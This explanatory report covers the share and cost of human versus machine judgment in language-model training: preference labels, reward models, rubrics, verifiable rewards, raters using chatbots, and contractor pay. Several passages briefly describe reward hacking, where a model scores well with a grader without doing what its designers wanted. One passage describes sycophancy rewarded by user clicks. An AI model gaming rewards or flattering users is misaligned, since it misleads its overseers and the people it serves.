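# Human and Machine Judgment in AI Training: Costs, Shares and Forecasts

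## What is a training signal, and where do people enter it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. Any information that guides this change is a training signal. Examples include a page of text, a worked answer to imitate, a judgment that one draft is better than another, and the result of a small program that counts words. People supplied most of the judgments used to train the first models that followed instructions. A growing part now comes from other models, automatic tests and written scoring guides. The human share is the part of training judgment that still comes from people. It is hard to determine because people enter training at several points and do different work at each.

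### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the model a huge quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A token is a short chunk of text, often a whole word. Anthropic compares the result to "a sophisticated autocomplete feature". People wrote much of this text, but for their own purposes, and nobody grades the model's guesses. Some of it is synthetic, which means that a model generated it. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens of text, including synthetic text.

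A pretrained model continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Given a request for a letter, it might well produce a second request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, describes three steps for training a model to do what users ask.

OpenAI began with demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits people to produce training data for AI developers). The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, the requests that a model receives. Training on demonstrations uses much the same arithmetic as pretraining, but the text is written specifically for training.

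Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Each ranking can be split into pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. A judgment that one of two or more outputs is better is called a preference label. OpenAI used these labels to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. The usual reason for having contractors rank answers instead of writing more demonstrations, given in Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

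The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In InstructGPT, the reward model scored answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The algorithm also subtracted a penalty from the score, which grew as the answers drifted away from those of the demonstration-trained model. Without such a penalty, training tends to find answers that score well with the reward model but read badly to people. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well with a grader without doing what the grader's designers wanted.

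A program can replace the reward model when an answer is plainly right or wrong. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Tülu 3*. The reward comes from an automatic check, such as an answer key or a unit test (a short program that checks whether a piece of code produces the expected result). A task is a prompt together with its grader, and each try by the model is an attempt. Tasks that involve more than writing an answer also need an environment, the setting the model acts in, such as a folder of code that it can edit and run.

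*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the mechanics. The model makes 16 attempts at each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts at a maths problem earn one point and the rest earn nothing (leaving aside a separate reward for format), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success then counts +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the four successes more likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt counts 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, which is one reason developers keep needing new and harder tasks. No person graded any of the roughly 5.3 million attempts (10,400 steps of 512 each) in the run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version that learned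 by this method alone.

Most requests have no answer key. For these, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an output, often written by experts. The scorer is usually a machine judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) divides current reinforcement learning for language models into three kinds, based on human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. The drawback of rubrics, it notes, is that the training signal depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

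### From a comparison to a score

A reward model needs a rule that connects "A beats B" with numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes as the backbone of reward modelling. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

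For example, a tenant whose boiler stopped working on 3 November might ask a model to write the landlord a letter, in under 200 words, requesting a repair. The model writes two drafts. Both state the fault and the date it began. Draft A is a polite request for a repair by 20 November. Draft B cites the repairs clause of the tenancy agreement and lists possible times for a visit, but it sets no deadline and includes a threat to withhold the rent.

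Suppose a half-trained reward model gives draft A a score of 2.0 and draft B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 0.82. Training then compares this prediction with the label, which is the contractor's actual choice. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the contractor picks A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely move. If the contractor picks B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the scores in B's favor about four and a half times as hard as it would have pushed them in A's.

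The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 0.82, so a reward model's score means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until the demonstrations averaged zero. To allow for raters' mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.82 to 0.79 and caps every prediction at 0.95, however large the difference in scores.

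The formula leaves out the contractor's reasons for preferring Draft A, which may have been its deadline, its politeness or its shorter length. As Lambert stresses, a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length.

### One letter, four ways to judge it

Human work on training signals falls into five roles:

- Writing: producing text that training uses, such as a prompt, a demonstration or a reference answer.
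- Comparing: deciding which of two or more outputs is better.
- Setting the standard: stating in words what a good output is.
- Building the test: making an automatic check, or the answer key that it relies on.
- Checking the result: reviewing what a machine judge or a test decided, and correcting it.

The simplest way to judge the boiler letter is to have a contractor compare both drafts and pick one. Every new pair needs a fresh judgment. Someone has also set a standard for the contractor to follow. According to Lambert, the developer and the data vendor agree on detailed instructions for each task, which outsiders normally never see. OpenAI did publish its instructions for InstructGPT, which include pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are.

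A machine judge can make the choice instead, guided by a constitution, a written statement of how a model should behave. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed this method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a model the conversation, one principle and two answers marked (A) and (B), and read off the probability it assigned to each letter. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". With the two boiler drafts, the judge might assign 0.9 to draft A because draft B contains a threat. The reward model is then trained on that 0.9 instead of the contractor's choice. Preference labels, scores and critiques that a model produces for use in training are called AI feedback.

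People set the standard in this arrangement. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, by a process they call "fairly ad hoc", and drew one at random for each comparison. The judge used these principles, and a few worked examples showing the format, to make 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts and supplied all 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness that went into the same reward model. DeepSeek later used AI feedback for helpfulness as well. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled in case it favoured one position.

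A constitution covers every request, while a rubric usually covers one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats both as sets of criteria at different levels of detail. A constitution's criteria are set before anyone has seen the request, and a rubric's are fitted to it. For the boiler letter, a housing lawyer might write the five criteria below. Their weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI paper that gives 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one, 0.3 to an optional one and 0.9 to avoiding a pitfall.

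| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the fault and the date it began | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Asks for a repair by a stated date | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Cites the repairs clause of the agreement | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Offers times for a visit | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Makes no threat to withhold rent | 0.9 | yes | no |

The machine judge answers yes or no for each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so draft A gets 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, and draft B gets 2.0/3.9, or 0.51. Anyone can see which criteria each draft met or missed, whereas a reward model's score gives no such breakdown. The judge can still get a criterion wrong, for instance when a draft only hints at stopping the rent. *Autorubric* (2026) likewise describes rubric rewards as interpretable, but says no program can verify them with certainty.

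Once the lawyer has written the rubric, it can be used to score any number of attempts at the letter, whereas a contractor comparing sixteen attempts would have 120 pairs to judge. But each new request needs a new rubric. The training experiment in *Autorubric* drew on 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each, or about 3,000 in total. A model can also write the rubric from a reference answer, in which case the expert writes the answer instead. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model this way, and it scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. The score was 34.8% with rubrics written by people and 32.0% with rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer.

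Rubrics also give people something specific to check. *APTER* (2026) describes a system in which a judge model scores answers on expert-grounded rubrics. Where human annotations exist, they can replace or calibrate the model's scores. For the boiler letters, the lawyer could re-score an audit sample (a set of cases that people judge to check a machine judge) and see how often the judge model had missed a threat.

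The tenant also asked for fewer than 200 words, which a program can check. A draft under the limit gets 1 and any other draft gets 0. A person wrote the test in a line or two of code and has nothing more to do, even if it scores millions of letters. The program checks only length, so if both drafts are 150 words long, both get 1, as would thirty words of abuse or an empty page. Gunjal and colleagues note that a verifiable reward is mathematically a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, so the two combine easily. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tags each criterion in a rubric for code if a program can extract the relevant value and match it against a known target, or for a machine judge if the criterion depends on meaning. In the boiler letter, code could check the word count and the date of the fault, while the judge would still assess the threat.

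### From video clips to reasoning models

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues made learning from comparisons practical for large neural networks. Their contractors compared pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors saw less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a new behaviour such as a backflip. After earlier trials on summaries, InstructGPT applied the method to general language requests in March 2022, and in December of that year *Constitutional AI* used a model to make the harmlessness comparisons. Training for the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, which write out long working before they answer, relied more on automatic checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without demonstrations or preference labels, and its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%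 during training. However, its answers mixed languages and were hard to read. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of conversational examples and brought back reward models for general requests. It used those reward models only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. By August 2026, *PaperGym* (2026) described verifiable rewards as the dominant method for training reasoning.

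The work people do has changed as training methods have changed. Lambert writes that, besides preference labels, developers now want people mainly for prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. The exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

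## How can the human share be measured?

Even someone with all of a developer's records would have to decide what to count before stating a human share. A contractor might take a few minutes to choose between two drafts, while a machine judge makes the same choice for a cent or so. A lawyer might spend a day on a rubric that then decides thousands of rewards. There are three sensible ways to add these up:

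- By count: the number of judgments that people made, as a share of all the judgments that guided training.
- By spending: the money the developer paid for people's judgments, as a share of its spending on all judgment. A wider version also includes compute, the chip time that training consumes.
- By authority: who wrote the standard that the judge applies, and who can overrule the judge.

### An invented run

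Except for the compute estimate per task, the numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A developer buys 100,000 comparisons from contractors at $10 each. A machine judge that follows a constitution makes another 5 million at $0.01 each. Experts write 2,000 tasks, each with a rubric, at $1,000 a task. The model attempts each task 64 times in each of five training runs, for a total of 640,000 attempts. A machine judge grades each attempt for $0.05. The attempts take $4.8 million of compute, or $2,400 per task. The per-task figure is an estimate by the company Mechanize that Barber and Denain cite in a study of this market for the research organisation Epoch AI.

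| Item | Number | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 100,000 | $10 | $1,000,000 |
| AI comparisons | 5,000,000 | $0.01 | $50,000 |
| Expert tasks with rubrics | 2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Machine grades for attempts | 640,000 | $0.05 | $32,000 |
| Compute for attempts | 640,000 | $7.50 | $4,800,000 |

People made 100,000 of the 5.74 million comparisons and grades, or about 1.7%. Their work accounts for $3 million of the $3.08 million the developer spent on judgment, or 97%. Adding the compute for the attempts raises the total to $7.88 million and lowers the human share of spending to 38%. If people wrote every rubric and the constitution, and can overrule the machine judge, they hold all the authority, so the developer could truthfully describe the same training as 2% human or as entirely under human direction.

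### What each measure leaves out

The human share by count shows how much of the training signal no person looked at, but it can change a great deal while people do the same work. Without the 5 million AI comparisons, which cost only $50,000, the human share by count would be 13.5% instead of 1.7%. The human share of spending on judgment would rise only from 97% to 99%.

The count also depends on what qualifies as one judgment. If each rubric has eight criteria and every yes or no is a separate judgment, the 640,000 grades become 5.1 million and the human share drops below 1%. Similarly, a contractor who ranked nine answers for InstructGPT made one judgment if the whole ranking is the unit, or 36 if each pairwise comparison is. Counting comparisons, people supplied 42.5% of the judgments behind the reward model in *Constitutional AI*. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the human share is zero, excluding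 the work of whoever wrote the answer keys.

Measuring the human share by spending gives more weight to judgments that are hard to get. A developer presumably wouldn't pay an expert $1,000 for something a model could do equally well for five cents. But prices also depend on things unrelated to judgment. Two founders of companies that sell tasks told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If the 2,000 tasks in the invented run cost $250 each instead of $1,000, the human share of spending including compute would fall from 38% to 24%, even though the experts wrote the same rubrics. Spending also leaves out work that nobody buys separately, such as the hours a developer's own staff put into a constitution.

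A bigger difficulty is deciding which compute to include. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024, which would make the human share 76% of the two combined. Their compute figure covers only the final training runs of leading models and excludes earlier research and the cost of building data centres. Their labelling figure is the estimated revenue of the main data vendors, which probably includes work for other models.

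Barber and Denain reach the opposite conclusion, that spending on compute far exceeds spending on environments. They compare the $1 billion or more that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments over a year with about $19 billion of projected research compute at OpenAI in 2026. This would make the human share roughly 5%, although the figure mixes two companies and leaves out preference labels. The two estimates don't really conflict, because one divides by the cost of the last training run and the other by the cost of a year of research. A spending share therefore means little unless its author states what the total includes. In the invented run, for example, adding $100 million for pretraining would reduce the human share of spending from 38% to under 3%.

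Authority is closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether humans are in charge of training, but it is also the hardest to measure. One could take the fraction of rubrics that people wrote, or the fraction of machine decisions that a person can reverse, but either could be 100% while nobody checks anything. If people in the invented run audited 5,000 machine decisions, they would see fewer than one in a thousand of the total. A written standard also leaves room for interpretation. In *Constitutional AI*, the model decided what words such as "wise" and "polite" in its principles meant for each pair of answers.

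In some datasets, people set the standard and a model applies it. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful steps in models' reasoning, eight annotators labelled a first set of sentences and helped the researchers refine the definitions. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset of 56,931 sentences, using some of the human labels as examples. People produced a small share of the labels but had a large say in how labels were defined, so the human share depends on which of these is measured. The researchers checked the model's work by comparing how often each label appeared in the human and machine sets, and found a close match. But matching frequencies don't show that the model put the labels on the right sentences.

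Authority can also shift towards the machine while people still supply most of the labels. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car adverts with their features labelled, used a language model to relabel all 5,440 records in one part of the work. The team then scored 44 annotator identities by their agreement with the model and, where possible, with one another. The rule they had fixed in advance flagged nobody, partly because few records had a second human label. They still removed two identities for disagreeing badly with the model, and replaced their labels on 30 records with the model's. One of the two had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. People reviewed every affected record before the change, so the model did not overrule the annotators on its own.

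### Hard cases

Some training signals mix human and machine work in ways that the definitions above don't settle.

A reward model trained on human labels years ago still reflects the labelers' preferences, but nobody looks at the answers it scores today. It makes sense to count the original labels once, in the run they were bought for, and to count every later score as a machine judgment. Suppose the 100,000 human comparisons in the invented run were three years old and the developer reused the old reward model. The human share by count would fall from 1.7% to zero, but the human share of spending on judgment would fall only from 97% to 96%, because experts still had to write the tasks. Human authority would weaken too, because the contractors judged answers from an older model and can't object to reward hacking by the new one.

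A machine judge learned from text that people wrote, and often from human preference labels as well. It still seems better to class its decisions as machine judgments, and to record the human influence under authority, through the standard that people gave the judge. If learning from people made a judgment human, the human share would be 100% whatever the developer did, because every language model learned from human text. The people who wrote that text also weren't judging anything for the developer.

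Suppose a model drafts a rubric and a person approves it. The person might rewrite half the criteria first or just click a button after ten seconds. If experts in the invented run approved model-written tasks for $100 each instead of writing them for $1,000, the human share of spending, including compute, would fall from 38% to 20%. Humans would still formally hold all the authority. To estimate how much of it the experts actually exercised, the developer could record how many criteria they changed or struck out.

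The order of work matters too, since a person who reads the draft first may go along with it. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected judgments on how AI agents handle private information, avoided this by having raters submit their labels, preference and explanation before they saw an AI-written comparison of the two responses. They could then revise their answers. An expert could likewise list the important criteria before opening the model's draft.

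Users' thumbs-up clicks are human judgments, and there can be enormous numbers of them. Adding 10 million clicks to the invented run would raise the human share by count from 1.7% to 64%. The human share of spending wouldn't change, because the clicks are free. The human share of authority wouldn't change either, because the developer decides what a click counts for. A user may click because an answer is correct or because it is flattering.

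Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that hundreds of paid OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of replies under written guides. One of their aims is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, whereas a user's thumbs-up might well reward sycophancy. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to get more careful labels from users, who compare answers while a built-in check estimates the quality of their labels. Even so, a report of the human share should list users' clicks separately from paid judgments.

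### Nominal and effective share

All the figures so far are nominal, meaning that they include every judgment a developer paid people to make. The effective share counts only the judgments people made themselves. The two differ when raters pass the work to a chatbot or don't do it at all.

The problem became well known in 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, $1 each to summarise abstracts of medical papers. The researchers trained a classifier to spot ChatGPT's style, using older human summaries and new ones from ChatGPT. It flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which suggests few false alarms.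 But the sample was tiny. The researchers had also deliberately picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, and they warned that the result might not apply to other kinds of work.

Later measurements vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who both copied questions and pasted in long text, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted to using AI. This identified 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organised activity, since 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses. Suspected AI use fell when the researchers disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, but 29%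 of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, have the best evidence so far, because they could see the chatbot conversations. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched these to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied or materially shaped an answer in 7,100 submissions (1%), with no detectable rise over the period. Most workers (68%) had made at least one such submission, but 21 people, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of them.

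The 1% estimate could be too high, because frequent ChatGPT users probably rely on it more than other workers do. It could also be too low, because the researchers did not collect histories from the other AI services that three quarters of the group used.

Two details in the study matter for preference labels. First, about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's own AI detector checks only open-ended text. Checking for copying and pasting, as Xu and Malkin did, would also miss a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks A. Second, there was almost no penalty for using AI, as researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 in which Sehgal and colleagues could see that the instructions prohibited it.

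These studies covered surveys and small jobs, and none looked at contractors who train commercial models. The only reports on those contractors don't give rates. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, a data vendor that employed two of the contractors, said it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches.

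*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports removing more than 350 annotators from its dataset of preference labels because they failed quality checks. Suspected use of AI to write explanations was one of several grounds for removal, so the number does not show how common such use was.

Some developers let annotators consult language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of human-verified preference labels for training reward models, for which annotators could do this under strict guidelines. For questions with an objective answer, a model first marked each response correct or incorrect, so the annotator still read the response but no longer had to check the facts. This may well produce better labels than unaided work, but the labels are nominally human even though a model did part of the judging.

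A rater can also contribute nothing even without using a chatbot. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) warns that unmonitored annotators will answer at random to save effort. Random answers are hard to detect in preference labels because people can legitimately disagree and there is usually no true answer to check against. Another contractor told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. These labels still count as human by every nominal measure.

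The table below applies some of the measured rates to the 100,000 human comparisons in the invented run. It shows how much the effective share could differ from the nominal one, and is not an estimate for any real model.

| Comparisons passed to a chatbot | Human share by count | Human share of spending on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None (nominal share) | 1.7% | 97% |
| 1%, as Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific | 1.7% | 97% |
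| 46%, the higher estimate of Veselovsky and colleagues | 0.9% | 82% |
| 84%, as Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk | 0.3% | 70% |

For carefully recruited raters, a figure near the 1% row seems more likely than the one in the last row. Assistance may be more common on expert tasks, because Sehgal and colleagues found more of it in longer and better-paid studies, and writing a rubric for $1,000 is both. A researcher at one of the newer AI companies raised the same worry about contractors with Barber and Denain: "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" If the experts in the invented run secretly had a chatbot write one rubric in ten, models would have set the standard for 200 of the 2,000 tasks, while the developer's records would still show human authority over all of them.

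## What does human judgment cost?

In the invented run, a contractor's comparison cost $10 and an expert's task cost $1,000. Both prices are plausible for 2026, but pay varies widely with the kind of work. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI models. A listing that summer offered $14 an hour for rating search results. Developers rarely publish what they pay for judgments, so most known figures come from job listings, data vendors and journalists.

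### The price of a comparison

Vendors mostly hire contractors at hourly rates, so the price of a comparison depends on how long it takes and how much the vendor keeps. OpenTrain's 2026 job listing *AI Response Evaluation Specialist* offers $20 to $40 an hour for entry-level work rating chatbot responses. At that rate, a contractor earns $3.33 to $6.67 for a ten-minute comparison. A vendor that pays contractors two thirds of its revenue, as Mercor does, would charge the developer $5 to $10. Choosing between two short drafts might take only two minutes and cost the developer $1 to $2.

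The same arithmetic gives a rough cost for earlier models' labels at 2026 pay. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. At half an hour per ranking, each would cost $15 to $30, and the whole set $0.5 million to $1 million. Since each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs, a single pair would cost about 40 cents to $5. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. At $5 to $10 each, a million would cost $5 million to $10 million. Neither total is what the companies paid, because pay has changed since then and the time per judgment is a guess.

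Harder problems cost more to label. Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per labelled item in the data used to train two models, one for reasoning and one for writing database queries. They didn't observe this price in a contract, but they note that their conclusions about the two models would hold even if the true price were $10.

### Hourly pay

The lowest-paid jobs require good language skills and attention to detail, but no professional qualification. UNC Charlotte's *Content Reviewer*, a university job board listing that closed in August 2026, lists pay of $14 an hour. ZipRecruiter's *Ai Rating Jobs* (2026) puts average US pay for AI rating at $27.65 an hour in June 2026, with most workers earning between $20.43 and $33.65.

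Professionals can get several times as much. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes vendors that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, sometimes for hundreds of dollars an hour. According to *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, Slashdot's summary of Bloomberg's November 2025 reporting, Mercor was advertising contract work at $20 to $185 an hour, and Surge AI was offering startup chief executives and venture capital partners as much as $1,000. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (July 2026) cites a Mercor listing for financial advisers at $90 to $150 an hour. The work included checking how a model builds a portfolio and plans retirement withdrawals.

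Bloomberg also reported the offer of $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, as summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The same report gives $170 an hour for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. These are the top rates for particular openings. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* cautions that they don't show how common such work is, or how reliably contractors can get paid hours. The EconoTimes article also reports an average of $110 an hour at Mercor in October 2026.

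Typical advertised pay is much closer to the generalist rates. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026), a job board that collects vendors' listings, shows a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026. *AI Training Coding Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) shows a median of $60 for coding work. The site may earn a commission when someone signs up through its links, so it has a reason to make the work look attractive. The median advertised rate may also be very different from the median worker's pay, since a vendor might hire hundreds of people through one generalist listing and only a handful through a specialist one.

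Pay also depends on the platform. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents is $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offers 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying. Some of this gap must come from grouping different jobs under the same heading, because a surgeon who writes a rubric and a clerk who sorts medical records might both count as medicine.

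The table lists these figures and the price of a finished reinforcement learning task, which Barber and Denain got from interviews with people who buy and sell such tasks. Pin, a company that sells recruiting software, gives an earlier average for Mercor, citing the website Big Think.

| Unit | Date | Work | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2022 | InstructGPT, one pair from a ranking | $0.40–$5 | Rough estimate at 2026 pay |
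| Comparison | 2023 | Llama 2 | $5–$10 | Rough estimate at 2026 pay |
| Comparison | 2026 | Generalist, ten minutes | $5–$10 | Estimate from the hourly rate at OpenTrain |
| Labelled item | 2025 | Reasoning problem or database query | $100 | Assumption by Zhu and Kang |
| Hour | 2025 | Average at Mercor | $95 | Pin, second-hand |
| Hour | Nov 2025 | Contract roles at Mercor | $20–$185 | Listings, via Slashdot |
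| Hour | Nov 2025 | Startup chief executives at Surge AI | up to $1,000 | Offer, via Slashdot |
| Hour | Jun 2026 | AI rating, US average | $27.65 | ZipRecruiter |
| Hour | Jul 2026 | Financial advisers at Mercor | $90–$150 | Listing, via InvestmentNews |
| Hour | Aug 2026 | Rating search results | $14 | Listing at UNC Charlotte |
| Hour | Oct 2026 | Average at Mercor | $110 | EconoTimes |
| Hour | Oct 2026 | Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | Listing, via PYMNTS |
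| Hour | Oct 2026 | Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Listing, via PYMNTS |
| Hour | Oct 2026 | Software engineers | up to $120 | Listing, via PYMNTS |
| Hour | Dec 2026 | Median of all listings | $50 | AITraining.jobs |
| Task | early 2026 | Prompt with a grader | $200–$2,000 | Interviews by Barber and Denain |

The hourly figures are contractors' earnings, while the prices per comparison and per task are what developers pay. If Mercor pays contractors an average of $110 an hour and this accounts for two thirds of its revenue, an hour of a contractor's time costs its customers about $165.

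A good hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about Mercor's contractors, follows a former content marketer who uses the pseudonym Katya. Some weeks after seeing an advert for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, she was invited to apply to Mercor, and she joined several hundred people writing example questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Mercor suspended the project two days after she started and cancelled it some days later. At the advertised $45 an hour, someone who worked two eight-hour days would earn $720, which is $9 an hour if they had kept 80 hours free over a fortnight.

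*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists waiting for work, unpaid training and low wages among the problems of US data workers. Both organisations campaign for such workers, but Katya's account suggests that irregular work affects better-paid contractors too.

### Fewer generalists, dearer experts

Several companies cut generalist work in the second half of 2025. Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers from Google's AI products, had laid off more than 200 people. Business Insider reported that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had dismissed about 500 generalist annotators. In November, Mercor reportedly ended a Meta project that had more than 5,000 workers and offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21.

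The xAI case is the most informative, because the company said at the same time that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. It evidently still wanted human judgment, but of a different kind. The other two cases are harder to interpret, because a vendor can lose a project when the customer is unhappy with its work, has finished collecting data or has found a cheaper supplier.

One good reason for developers to spend more on experts and less on generalists is that ordinary ratings have already produced much of the improvement they can. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on such ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much practical work. Software was an exception, because a program can check whether code runs. Developers then paid professionals billions of dollars to write similarly strict standards for other fields. *Feeding the machine*, an article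 about the data industry, likewise attributes most recent improvements to smaller datasets that experts make to order and AI companies buy at premium prices.

Generalists also face more competition. OpenTrain's listing is open to applicants worldwide, and a machine judge can make a simple comparison for about a cent. To hire a lawyer, a developer has to offer pay that competes with what the lawyer could earn from clients. The developer can afford this because it uses expert work many times. In the invented run, each $1,000 task was used for 320 attempts, which works out to about $3 an attempt.

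The gap is clearly wide, but it is less clear that it is still growing. Surge AI was already offering $1,000 an hour in 2025, so the top rate has not obviously risen. Mercor's average rose by about 16% between the two reports, from $95 to $110, but this could happen without anyone getting a raise if the company hired more doctors and fewer generalists. Routine work has not disappeared either. PYMNTS reports that experts make up only 30% of participants on Prolific, and that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs.

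Expert pay could fall too, if enough professionals want the work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. Foody is Mercor's chief executive and was announcing a new round of investment, so he had reason to choose a large number. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour.

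### Vendors' accounts

Where the money goes is clearest at Mercor, because The Information obtained a financial document about the company. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises The Information's report in Chinese. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of it, or $560 million, came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. The revenue is gross, so it includes the money Mercor passes on to its contractors, which is about two thirds of the total, or some $410 million.

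That left a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026, up from around 27% in 2025. Developers' spending on "human data" is therefore about 50% more than people earn for their judgments. In the invented run, if the developer's vendors kept as much as Mercor, contractors and experts would receive about $2 million of the $3 million spent on human judgment.

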